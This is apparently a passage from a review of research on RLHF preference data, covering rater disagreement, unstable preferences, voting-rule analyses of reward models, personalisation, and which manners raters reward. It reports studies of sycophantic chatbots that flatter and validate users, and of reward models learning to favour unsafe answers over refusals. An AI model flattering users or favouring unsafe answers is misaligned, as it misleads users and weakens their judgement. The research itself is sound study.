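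When a task is unclear, raters have to guess what the user wanted. If someone asks a model to "improve" an email to their landlord, one rater may reward a firmer version and another a friendlier one. They may have the same standards of courtesy but different ideas of the user's goal. A clearer prompt, or a reply asking the user what they want, would remove much of this disagreement.

Raters still differ in taste when the task is clear. The researchers found that people often disagree about length, although raters as a group are known to prefer longer replies. They also disagree about formatting, and about replies suited to readers with different backgrounds and goals. A beginner may welcome an explanation that an expert finds patronising. Neither is wrong, and further training would only teach one of them to hide their preference.

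Raters disagree about refusals in two ways. They may differ over whether a model should have refused at all, which is mostly a question about content. They also disagree when both replies they are comparing refuse, when they may be judging mainly manner. For example, one reply might refuse in a single polite sentence, while the other explains the danger and suggests an alternative. Some people may find the longer refusal considerate, while others may feel lectured.

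Of the four causes, only errors, such as overlooking a false statement, fit the usual view of disagreement as noise. A developer who discards all contested pairs to remove errors will also discard cases where people want different manners of response. Raters' written reasons, like those in Community Alignment, can help tell the causes apart.

### When the same rater gives two answers

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) challenge the assumption, made in the discussion so far, that an attentive rater has a preference to report. They draw on survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political questions at different times.

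They divide responses into four types. A preference is absent when a rater has no view but fills in the form anyway. A constructed preference is one the rater forms on the spot. A response is mismeasured when it reflects confusion or inattention. A genuine preference tends to stay much the same over time and across different wordings, although it may not yet be fully settled.

To look for these types in PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of near-identical items that the same person had scored at least 15 points apart. They found 136 inconsistent pairs among 683, or 20%. But an appendix reports 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. The larger set probably includes different replies to the same message, which PRISM's raters were asked to score differently.

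The strictest test, which is easier to interpret, covers 44 cases in which a participant gave different scores to the same reply, by the same model, to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these cases as absent preferences, 14 as constructed, four as mismeasured and one as genuine but unsettled. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could reasonably seem either balanced or evasive. A third gave both 1 and 47 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.

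Such gaps show that the scores are unstable, but not that the person had no preference. PRISM participants saw each reply alongside others, so an ordinary greeting could deserve a high score next to three poor ones and a low score next to three better ones. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider adds noise within a person's own ratings. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two replies from the same model, which can be identical. Some of the repeats may therefore have appeared side by side, and a participant who expected a difference might have tried to find one.

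The classification also depended heavily on what the researchers thought a person could care about. They labelled all 18 inconsistencies on greetings and other generic exchanges as absent preferences because they saw no plausible basis for a preference. But a greeting consists almost entirely of manner, and someone might reasonably find "Hi there!" too chirpy, though this would not explain why the same person once gave it the top score. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that an absent preference and a very unstable constructed one can look identical. They examined only inconsistent cases, so the 57% they classified as absent is not an estimate of how common absent preferences are among raters.

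Their second test used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. On three pairs of prompts that a single researcher had judged equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 71% of cases and by more than 30 in 17%. One person rated a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms at 100, and a request to maximise its power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown at 0. The phrase "maximize reactor power output" may have made the second aim sound more legitimate. On four other pairs, where the same researcher had judged one prompt more harmful, people rated that prompt clearly lower in 8% of cases.

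Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority's judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. They measured inconsistency from the variance of each person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, rather than from answers to repeated questions. They divided that variance by the variance expected in random sets of the same person's ratings. A careful rater who distinguished trivial privacy questions from dangerous ones could therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who rated every privacy question 80 would appear perfectly consistent.

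The figures of 13.19 points and 18.6% also seem to overstate the effect of removing inconsistent raters. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half, so keeping only the more consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points. An appendix reports that 17 prompts change verdict when only the more consistent raters vote, and 11 when only the less consistent ones do. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so 18.6% appears to be the two counts added together. If so, removing the inconsistent raters would flip about 11% of verdicts. The simulation drew five raters at a time, and using a random half of the raters would presumably flip some close votes too, but the paper gives no such baseline.

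The two groups seem to judge harm differently, and a developer who kept only one of them would probably train a stricter or more lenient model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether that model would be better. They also found that demographic and psychological traits hardly predicted who was inconsistent, so developers can't avoid the problem by selecting raters for those traits.

Despite their headline numbers, they accept that many comparisons carry real information, particularly when one reply is clearly better, and that choosing between two concrete replies can be easier than answering an abstract question. They also write that a rater who chooses the same reply in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and that training on it can be defensible.

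In the spreadsheet example, 65 of 100 raters preferred the courteous reply. That split could have come from 65 people who always prefer it and 35 who never do, or from 100 people who each prefer it 65% of the time. A reward model would learn the same gap in score from either group, but only the first group includes a minority with a stable preference that a developer could try to serve. Asking the raters some of the questions again would show which explanation is right. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 labelling job would cost about $250.

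Asking raters to judge the same item twice doesn't show whether they interpret the question the same way as each other, though. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every consistency test even though their labels measure different things.

### Liking a reply and benefiting from it

People can also have a stable preference for replies that do them no good. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this for sycophancy in three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

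In the first two experiments, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute. They then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. The first experiment also varied whether the reply's style was warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like, and the second varied whether participants thought a human or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table gives the estimated effect of an endorsing reply compared with a critical one, in points on a seven-point scale.

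| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, style varied | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dispute, stated author varied | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants liked the endorsing replies better, although these replies left them more certain they were right and less willing to apologise or change. In the first and third experiments, they also trusted the endorsing model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. A rater scoring these conversations for quality would have given higher scores to the replies that made reconciliation less likely.

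Surprisingly, the warm style had no significant effect on how right participants felt, how willing they were to make amends, or how highly they rated the replies' quality. The endorsement itself affected participants, even when it was coolly worded. Making a sycophantic model sound less gushing would therefore probably not solve the problem, and warmth need not be harmful if the advice is sound.

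Straight after a single exchange, Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do. Participants also wrote messages to the other person, and 75% of those written after criticism contained an apology or admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after endorsement. These messages are closer to real behaviour than stated intentions are, but an apology is only a benefit if one is due. Nobody had judged the real disputes, as Reddit had the imagined ones, so some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also had no neutral condition, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

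Sycophancy can also distort how people see themselves. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* describes experiments on political discussions. In the first, 1,083 American participants talked to GPT-4o about gun control, some of them using a version instructed to validate and affirm their views. According to the headline, flattering chatbots led people to rate themselves more favourably against others.

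Advice can also fail to help without being sycophantic. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025) compared people who received personal advice from a model with people who had casual conversations with one. Many followed the advice. Their well-being dipped for a while and then showed no lasting difference from the comparison group's. A preference label collected at the end of the conversation could not have recorded the dip or the lack of later gain.

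## Theory: whose judgement counts and how judgements are combined

Suppose a developer shows 100 people the spreadsheet reply that reassured a user who had never claimed to be "not technical", and asks them whether it is condescending. Forty say yes. What the developer should do next depends on why it asked. Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers rarely make their reasons for asking clear.

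Coyne describes three roles for raters. On the extension model, they apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. On the evidence model, they tell the designers something new. On the authority model, they help decide how the system should behave, and their decision counts because they represent the public, whether or not they have found a correct answer.

### One question, three jobs

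The table applies Coyne's criteria to the question about condescension. Evidence has two rows because it can concern either a fact about the reply or a community's standards.

| Raters' job | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the answers | What 40 yeses in 100 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers do | "Does this breach our policy on talking down to users?" | Compare them with the designers' answers | No, unless the designers disagree |
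| Evidence about a fact | People who are good at spotting condescension | "Given what you know, does this talk down to the user?" | See whether raters agree | Probably no |
| Evidence about community standards | A representative sample | "Would people in your community find this condescending?" | Check the sample, not the agreement | Opinion is split 40 to 60 |
| Authority | A random, representative group | "Should the system be allowed to talk to users like this?" | Check that the process was fair | Whatever a fair voting rule makes of them |

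A "no" is reasonable in the second row if each rater judges independently and is right more often than not, because a majority is then more reliable than one person. In the third row, a "no" would discard the finding. Coyne leaves the voting rule for the authority model open, since choosing one is a question of fairness. Majority rule is a natural starting point, partly because people who lose one vote can hope to win others. That reason seems weaker for manners, because someone who dislikes a chatbot's default tone loses the same vote in every conversation.

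Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular situation often notice harms that outsiders miss. For example, someone who has been talked down to about computers for years may be better than a linguist at spotting condescension in the spreadsheet reply. A developer who accepts this view needs a wide variety of raters, but not necessarily groups in proportion to their share of the population.

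Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, because OpenAI screened raters for agreement with its researchers, and Anthropic's early work as evidence, because Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" for themselves. Either approach can make sense, but confusing them can defeat the purpose of using raters. If a company recruits a varied group to learn how different people hear a reply, then drops everyone who disagrees with its staff, it loses the differences it wanted to learn about. Coyne also suspects that vague instructions lower agreement. A rater who has to judge whether a reply is "harmless" can't tell whether to use the company's standard, the public's or their own.

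Coyne mostly assigns tone to extension, on the grounds that a company has a claim to decide how its own product talks. Judging whether a tone is offensive or culturally appropriate calls for evidence about community standards. Condescension doesn't fit neatly into either category. A company may be entitled to choose a cheerful tone, but it can't establish by preference alone that the tone doesn't belittle people, so it needs to hear from them.

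### Can a paid rater have authority?

An obvious objection to the authority model is that developers choose the raters, write their questions, pay them and can dismiss them, so it is hard to see how the raters' judgements could bind the developers.

Coyne accepts that nobody gains authority just by taking a labelling job. But raters could gain some if they were a random or representative sample of the population and the company agreed to be bound by their decisions. Governments do something similar when they create independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. A company could likewise settle the questions and the voting rule in advance, then let the raters decide without interfering.

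This shows that raters could have authority, but not that any do. Coyne concedes that companies seldom give explicit consent. Whoever sets the questions and the voting rule has also decided a good deal before the raters begin, and a company that dislikes a result can usually change its mind more easily than a government can abolish an agency. DeepMind's pool of British graduates would fail the test of representativeness anyway. Coyne warns that a company that presents raters like these as the voice of the public can appear to hand over responsibility it has kept.

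### What pooling does when raters differ

Even a developer with a clear purpose has to combine the raters' labels, and standard training does this without the developer choosing how. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't part of the reward model's input. This most obviously includes the rater's identity, but also the instructions they were following and passing influences on their judgement.

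In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most of these customers come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are US government aid for low-income students. The poorer minority badly needs the information. The reward model is trained on everyone's labels but not their incomes, and the chatbot learns to mention the grants less.

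Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that in such cases standard preference learning follows the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each reply by its average win rate against the others. The theorem assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give each reply any score, and raters who compare every pair equally often.

This is because the pushes on a reply's score, described in the first section, cancel when its predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its actual wins. A reply with a higher score has more predicted wins, and therefore more actual wins, so ranking replies by score is the same as ranking them by total wins.

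A model could be blunt, neutral or deferential when telling a user that their business plan has a serious flaw. If 55% of raters rank blunt over neutral over deferential, and the other 45% rank neutral over deferential over blunt, then blunt beats each of the others by 55 to 45. Its win rates add up to 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10. Neutral loses narrowly to blunt but beats deferential unanimously, for a total of 0.45 + 1.00 = 1.45. Deferential gets 0.45. The pooled reward model therefore ranks neutral first.

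Solving the Bradley-Terry equations for these raters shows how far the scores depart from what anyone said.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt or neutral | 55% | 37% |
| Blunt or deferential | 55% | 73% |
| Neutral or deferential | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong because no single set of scores can describe two groups with different rankings. The scores for neutral and blunt differ by about 0.53. At β = 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of neutral over blunt by roughly 200, so a model that started out using both equally would almost stop being blunt.

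*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of work that applies voting theory to alignment, explains that the Borda count rewards broad acceptability. By that standard, neutral is a fair compromise, because nobody ranks it last, while 45% rank blunt last. The classic complaint is that the rule favours bland options over distinctive ones. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) calls this "mediocrity promotion". In its example, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. DPO favours medium summaries, although these have the lowest average value to users.

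The answer depends on how strongly people feel. Neutral is the better choice if the 55% barely care and the 45% find bluntness insulting, but the worse one if the 55% find neutral replies evasive and the 45% hardly mind bluntness. Raters produce the same labels in both situations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such comparisons, however many it has, can always rank replies by their average value to raters.

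### Changing the winner without changing anyone's mind

Neutral replies rank first only because they always beat deferential ones. Suppose raters compare random pairs from a pool in which blunt and neutral replies are equally common. Neutral replies rank first if deferential replies make up more than 10% of the pool, and blunt replies rank first if deferential replies make up less. Shirali and colleagues give an example in which raising one reply's share of the pool from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two. Collecting more labels wouldn't stop the ranking from depending on the mix of replies in the pool.

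This matters because language models generate the pool of replies. A model that writes the same deferential answer in many slightly different wordings will raise the score of neutral answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to near-copies, but developers then need a measure of when two replies are near-copies, which is hard to specify for manner. For example, adding "you can do this!" to the spreadsheet reply barely changes its text but makes it more patronising.

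Halpern and colleagues report that many developers settle each pair by majority vote before they train the reward model, which can also change the winner. With enough raters, this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many head-to-head contests they win, and the blunt reply comes first. With only five raters per pair, drawn from the example's population, a majority would favour blunt over neutral just 59% of the time, and neutral would still have the higher total. Blunt overtakes neutral at about 19 raters per pair.

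NVIDIA used a more elaborate rule for an open dataset. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five ratings for each pair on a scale from −3 to 3, and kept the three that agreed most. If those three still differed by more than two points, they dropped the pair, reasoning that it was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something. Otherwise they averaged the three ratings and rounded. The remaining ratings had a weighted kappa of 0.89, far above the figures in the previous section, though Wang and colleagues credit this partly to the filtering. The rule is sensible for catching mistakes in code, but for tone it may remove exactly the pairs on which people have different tastes.

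Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who understood the Borda count could exploit it. If everyone who favours blunt pretended to prefer deferential to neutral, neutral's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90 and blunt would win with 1.10. Paid raters working separately have little reason to try this, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

Some theorists think the criticism of RLHF as a voting rule goes too far. In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) try to reconcile its practical success with its apparent failures in theory. As *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) summarises their defence, RLHF does rank a majority favourite first if only one rater labels each pair. Much early data was labelled this way. But a real reward model also learns from similar pairs in other conversations,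 where other raters may have chosen differently. If raters disagreed about bluntness, the model would probably still receive conflicting labels.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (2024) also examines the limits of the comparison with voting. An election has a fixed list of candidates. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that in RLHF the possible replies are practically endless and the model changes while people are still labelling. A real reward model must also score every reply with shared parameters, which can have worse effects than the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues prove that training a simple kind of reward model can lead it to rank two replies in the opposite order to the one every rater chose.

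A different voting rule wouldn't necessarily protect the minority either. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) proposes choosing a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average. In the example, that mixture contains only blunt replies, so the 45% get their least favourite manner in every conversation.

### Separate scores for separate qualities

One way to reduce hidden context is to ask raters about specific faults instead of an overall verdict. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked raters to mark three kinds of fault in answers to factual questions: irrelevant or incoherent passages, factual errors and missing information. The researchers trained a reward model for each kind of fault and added up the scores using weights they chose.

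Raters agreed more about particular faults than about which answer was better overall. The reward model for missing information correctly predicted raters' comparisons 70.9% of the time, against 57.2% for one trained on overall preferences. Raters then compared a language model trained on separate scores with one trained on overall preferences. They preferred the first in 30.5% of cases and the second in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.

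None of those three faults concerns manner, but toxicity, the subject of a second experiment, comes closer. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to be less toxic by scoring its text after every sentence instead of once at the end. The average toxicity of the worst of four outputs was 0.192 before training, 0.130 after training with a single score, and 0.081 after training with a score for every sentence. Scoring by sentence might also help reduce condescension, since one patronising sentence can spoil an otherwise good reply.

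Separate scores work well where raters agree that a reply is blunt but disagree about whether bluntness is good. They can share a score for bluntness and disagree about its weight, which someone still has to set. Wu and colleagues found that their rewards traded off against each other. When they halved the weight on relevance, answers became 46% longer, and were more complete and accurate but less relevant. Developers also have to define the faults afresh for each task and use more computing power on scoring. Coyne also recommends separate pipelines for separate qualities, but admits that developers still face the question of whose judgement counts when they weigh one quality against another.

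### Predicting the spread of opinion

A developer can instead keep the overall verdict and train the reward model to predict a range of scores for each reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues call their method distributional preference learning. It predicts either an average and a variance or a probability for each of several possible scores. A neutral reply might get a narrow range around a middling score, while a blunt one might get a wide range or two separate peaks.

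They tested this on HH-RLHF by pooling its helpfulness and harmlessness labels without telling the reward model which was which. They measured how much of the variation in scores the text itself explained, and the result was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and only 0.53 for the pool. The lower result for the pool showed that the method could detect that information was missing.

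Developers can also be cautious by judging each reply on the low end of its predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the pool scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. The version that gives a probability to each score did worse when they used its average, at 32.1%, so the extra information was not enough by itself. When they used the bottom 1% of the range, the figure fell to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2% with either method, two percentage points below the ordinary model's.

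Applied to manner, the same caution would penalize any tone that a few people hate, even if many people love it. It would make the model neutral by design, whereas neutrality is a side effect of the Borda count. A wide range also shows only that raters disagree, not who they are or what they want.

### Protecting the worst-off group

If the developer knows which raters belong to which group, it can train the model to do as well as possible for the group it serves worst. Suppose both groups in the example give 1 to their favourite manner, 0.5 to their second choice and 0 to their last. A model that is always blunt scores 0 with the 45%, while one that is always neutral scores at least 0.5 with everybody. A model that is blunt in a third of its replies and neutral in the rest does better still, averaging 0.67 with each group.

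Comparisons can't establish those scores, because labels reveal only the gaps between a group's scores. The labels would be the same if the 45% had scores of 2, 1.5 and 1. The other group would then never be better off than the 45%, and the rule would choose blunt every time. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that, among rules that combine the groups' scores for each reply, only weighted sums are sure to give the same ranking for every set of scores that fits the labels.

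*Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) avoids comparing groups' scores by looking for models that can't be improved for one group without harming another. This rules out a deferential model, since everyone prefers a neutral one, but it doesn't determine whether a neutral or a blunt model is better.

Better data would help, because one comparison per rater can't distinguish an indifferent population from one split evenly between strong opposing views, as Halpern and colleagues explain. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough to work out which types of rater exist and how common they are. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for ternary preferences, which involve three options, when developers can't observe raters' types. Even with perfect data,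 a rule based only on the worst-off group ignores that group's size, so a very small group with extreme tastes could determine the model's manner for everyone. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider catering to extremes in this way potentially dangerous.

### A reward model for each person

Personalisation adapts a model's manner to each user instead of seeking one manner for everybody. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* describes a reward model that infers a hidden variable for each user and adjusts its scores accordingly. If this worked perfectly in the example, 55% of users would get blunt replies and 45% would get neutral ones, so every user would get their first choice.

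Shirali and colleagues note that training and storing a separate reward model for each user is expensive. The developer also needs personal data, and a user's ratings may be too unstable to reveal what they want. A larger worry is that people often like to be agreed with. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that placing a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also links stored user profiles with more agreement, but argues that a model can consider how users see themselves and still give constructive advice. Both studies tested profiles in the prompt rather than personalised reward models. A reward model fitted to one person's choices would, if anything, have more opportunity to learn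 that the person enjoys agreement.

Personalisation also requires models that can use what they are told about a user. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 165,888 comparisons built from invented users. Each user had preferences on four aspects of style (length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth) and a set of values based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. GPT-4o wrote replies that expressed opposing values, then rewrote them in different styles. Four AI judges and two trained reward models had to pick the reply that suited the user.

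With the full profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, the best model chose correctly no more than 75% of the time. With only the relevant statements, accuracy was over 99%. The second figure is slightly inflated, because Ghate and colleagues had kept only conversations that GPT-4.1 judged perfectly when given just those statements. The gap still suggests that the models mainly had trouble finding the relevant parts of a profile. The tests used small or fast models from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

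When one reply matched the user's values and the other matched their preferred style, all six models favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points. They still favoured it when Ghate and colleagues cut the profile to four statements of each kind. A religious user who likes warm replies might therefore get a warm one that dismisses their faith. Warmth was also the hardest of the four styles, with accuracy about three points lower, and no profile mentioned respect, so the preference for style is less encouraging for manners than it first appears. A user who asks for warmth hasn't said whether "you can do this!" sounds encouraging or patronising to them.

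## Analyses of preference data: which manners raters reward

Raters seldom have to explain why they chose a reply, but patterns appear across thousands of choices. If replies with jokes usually lose to replies without them, the labels discourage joking, whatever each rater's reasons. Several research groups have searched preference datasets for such patterns, and they report quite different preferences about manners.

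### Finding features nobody thought to look for

Researchers can pick a feature, such as politeness, and check whether raters tend to prefer the reply with more of it, but this only tests preferences that somebody already suspected. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a method that generates the features automatically.

They first converted each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and subtracted one reply's embedding from the other's to represent how the two differ. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a limited set of features. It had 32 features for each dataset but could use only about four per pair, which pushed it towards contrasts that recur in many pairs.

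At this stage a feature is just a column of numbers. To name it, the researchers gave GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature was strong and had it describe the contrast in words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then applied that description to 300 other pairs. If its answers didn't correlate with the original numbers, the researchers dropped the feature.

The last step relates the features to raters' choices, with one regression for each feature:

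P(reply A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ).

Here z is the feature's value for the pair and ℓ is the difference in word count. Including ℓ separates the effect of a feature such as friendliness from that of length. Movva and colleagues then convert β into a change in win rate. If two replies are equally long and only one has the feature, a change of +9% means that the reply with the feature wins about 54.5% of the time and the other about 45.5%, a gap of nine percentage points.

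The researchers left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems. Correctness may decide most of those comparisons, and embeddings are unlikely to capture it.

The named features explain a good part of raters' choices. They predicted choices with an average score of 0.67, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while a full reward model scored 0.77. The reward model therefore learns something from the labels that the named features don't capture. In Community Alignment, where some raters wrote down their reasons, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the features active in that pair. The test for a match was fairly generous, though, since 33% matched at least one of four features picked at random from the inactive ones.

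### Different raters, different manners

Movva and colleagues analysed seven datasets. One comes from Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena, a public website where people put a question to two models and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a leaderboard. Another dataset uses Reddit votes on comments, so its replies come from people. The table gives some of the results about manner.

| Dataset | Feature of the reply | Change in win rate | How often it occurs |
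|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Advises directly, without a clarifying question | +7% | 24% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9% | 10% |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8% | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19% | 45% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
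| Community Alignment | Optimistic, leaves out criticism | +12% | 10% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement in place of guidance | +10% | 18% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7% | 10% |

On subjects such as abortion and religion, PRISM's participants seem to have wanted a calm account of several views, which is close to fairness between viewpoints. They gave lower ratings to replies that took a firm side, and still lower ratings to replies that declined to say anything.

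On other features, preferences conflict between datasets. To compare them, Movva and colleagues had an AI judge look for the same features in 10,000 pairs from each dataset. Flippant jokes helped a reply on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone was a clear advantage in Chatbot Arena, but in PRISM it carried the largest penalty of any feature they compared. Replies that took a critical stance did well on Reddit but badly in Community Alignment.

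These conflicts may reflect differences in subject rather than in the raters. PRISM steered many participants towards controversial subjects, and someone who enjoys a joke about a hot dog may not want one about abortion. But developers often train on several datasets at once, and Movva and colleagues warn that opposing preferences may cancel out or have unexpected effects. A reward model can avoid some of this if the prompt makes the setting obvious, but not if raters preferred a formal answer to a plain question in one dataset and a chatty answer to the same question in another.

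Some datasets hardly test manner. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction for conversations about values, but PRISM's replies came from 21 models, while Community Alignment's came from one model told to express diverse values. As a result, PRISM's replies differ mainly in style, tone and willingness to answer, while Community Alignment's differ more in content. A developer can check how replies differ before paying any raters, because the first two steps of the method don't use the labels.

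Refusals carry the largest penalty in the table. In most of the Chatbot Arena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, one reply was a justified refusal and the other was an unsafe answer, and voters overwhelmingly picked the unsafe one. Movva and colleagues took up to 1,000 of these pairs, swapped the chosen and rejected replies, and trained a small reward model on the altered data. On the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a reward model benchmark where guessing scores 25%, accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on other subjects didn't change significantly.

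A score of 8.9% is far worse than guessing, so the original votes had taught the reward model to favour unsafe answers. Only the labels changed between the two versions, so the comparison is much better evidence of cause than a regression. It is weaker evidence about manner, because people who wanted the forbidden content would probably have voted against even the politest refusal. Relabelling corrects raters who failed to apply the developer's standard if we accept Coyne's extension model, but it overrules them if we accept the authority model.

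### Putting a number on a preference

A feature can have a large effect on win rate and still matter little overall, if few pairs differ in it. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, combine both considerations in one measure. An AI annotator, Gemini 2.5 Flash in their main experiments, reads each pair and picks the reply that shows more of a given trait, or answers "both" or "neither". They compare these picks with the human choices and calculate

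strength = κ × relevance.

Strength is relevance multiplied by Cohen's kappa. Relevance is the share of all pairs in which the annotator picked one reply, and kappa is calculated on those pairs with chance agreement set at 50%. Suppose replies differ in confidence in 42% of pairs, and people choose the more confident one in 70% of those. Kappa is (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.4, and strength is 0.4 × 0.42, or about 0.17.

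Put more simply, strength equals the share of all pairs in which the trait wins minus the share in which it loses. In the example, the more confident reply wins in 29.4% of pairs and loses in 12.6%, which again gives 16.8%. A strength of 0.17 could come from a slight preference in every pair (58.5% to 41.5%) or a unanimous one in 17% of pairs.

Structured formatting (0.17) and verbosity (0.16) scored highest in 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, collected between June and August 2024. Greater factual correctness scored 0.11, and more confident statements scored 0.10. Admitting limitations or uncertainty and refusing to answer each scored −0.05, and an avoidant tone scored −0.07.

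The two methods can be checked against each other, because multiplying Movva and colleagues' change in win rate by how often a feature occurs roughly gives its strength. For refusals in Chatbot Arena, −0.31 × 0.16 is −0.05, the same as in Feedback Forensics. For formatting, 0.19 × 0.45 is 0.09, half of the 0.17 that Findeis and colleagues found. Findeis and colleagues didn't control for length, which may explain much of the difference, since formatted answers are often long. The neutral, formal tone that PRISM's participants liked comes to just 0.009 because few pairs differed in it.

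Chatbot Arena's voters favoured confident replies and marked down admissions of uncertainty, and HH-RLHF's raters also penalised uncertainty. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model might learn to penalise all expressions of doubt, when the raters only wanted an answer where one was possible. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured replies that the annotator judged more accurate. Since confidence is appropriate when an answer is correct, some of the reward for confidence may be a reward for accuracy.

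Findeis and colleagues also analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair. All of them favoured formal language, the experts least (0.10 to 0.11), the non-experts slightly more (0.12 to 0.13) and GPT-4 Turbo most (0.17). Preferences for verbosity and formatting followed the same order. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the AI judge may rely on simpler rules of thumb. If so, replacing people with AI judges would exaggerate people's preferences about manner.

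The same measure can compare two models. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick while a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Given the same prompts, the experimental version was more verbose and more enthusiastic than the released one in nearly every pair of responses (0.97 and 0.95), and usually less formal (−0.37). The site's voters reward both verbosity and informality, but the comparison can't show whether Meta had those preferences in mind.

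### Why studies disagree about politeness

In PRISM, Findeis and colleagues found that people preferred more polite and less casual language. In HH-RLHF, *Preference learning in shades of gray* reports practically no correlation between whether raters chose a reply and its politeness markers (−0.007) or positive sentiment (0.017).

This could be because PRISM's replies came from models by many developers, while HH-RLHF's came from Anthropic's models and may have been more alike. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label HH-RLHF texts as helpful or not and harmless or not. It gave both texts in a pair the same labels 73% of the time. Perhaps the replies in most pairs were also about equally polite.

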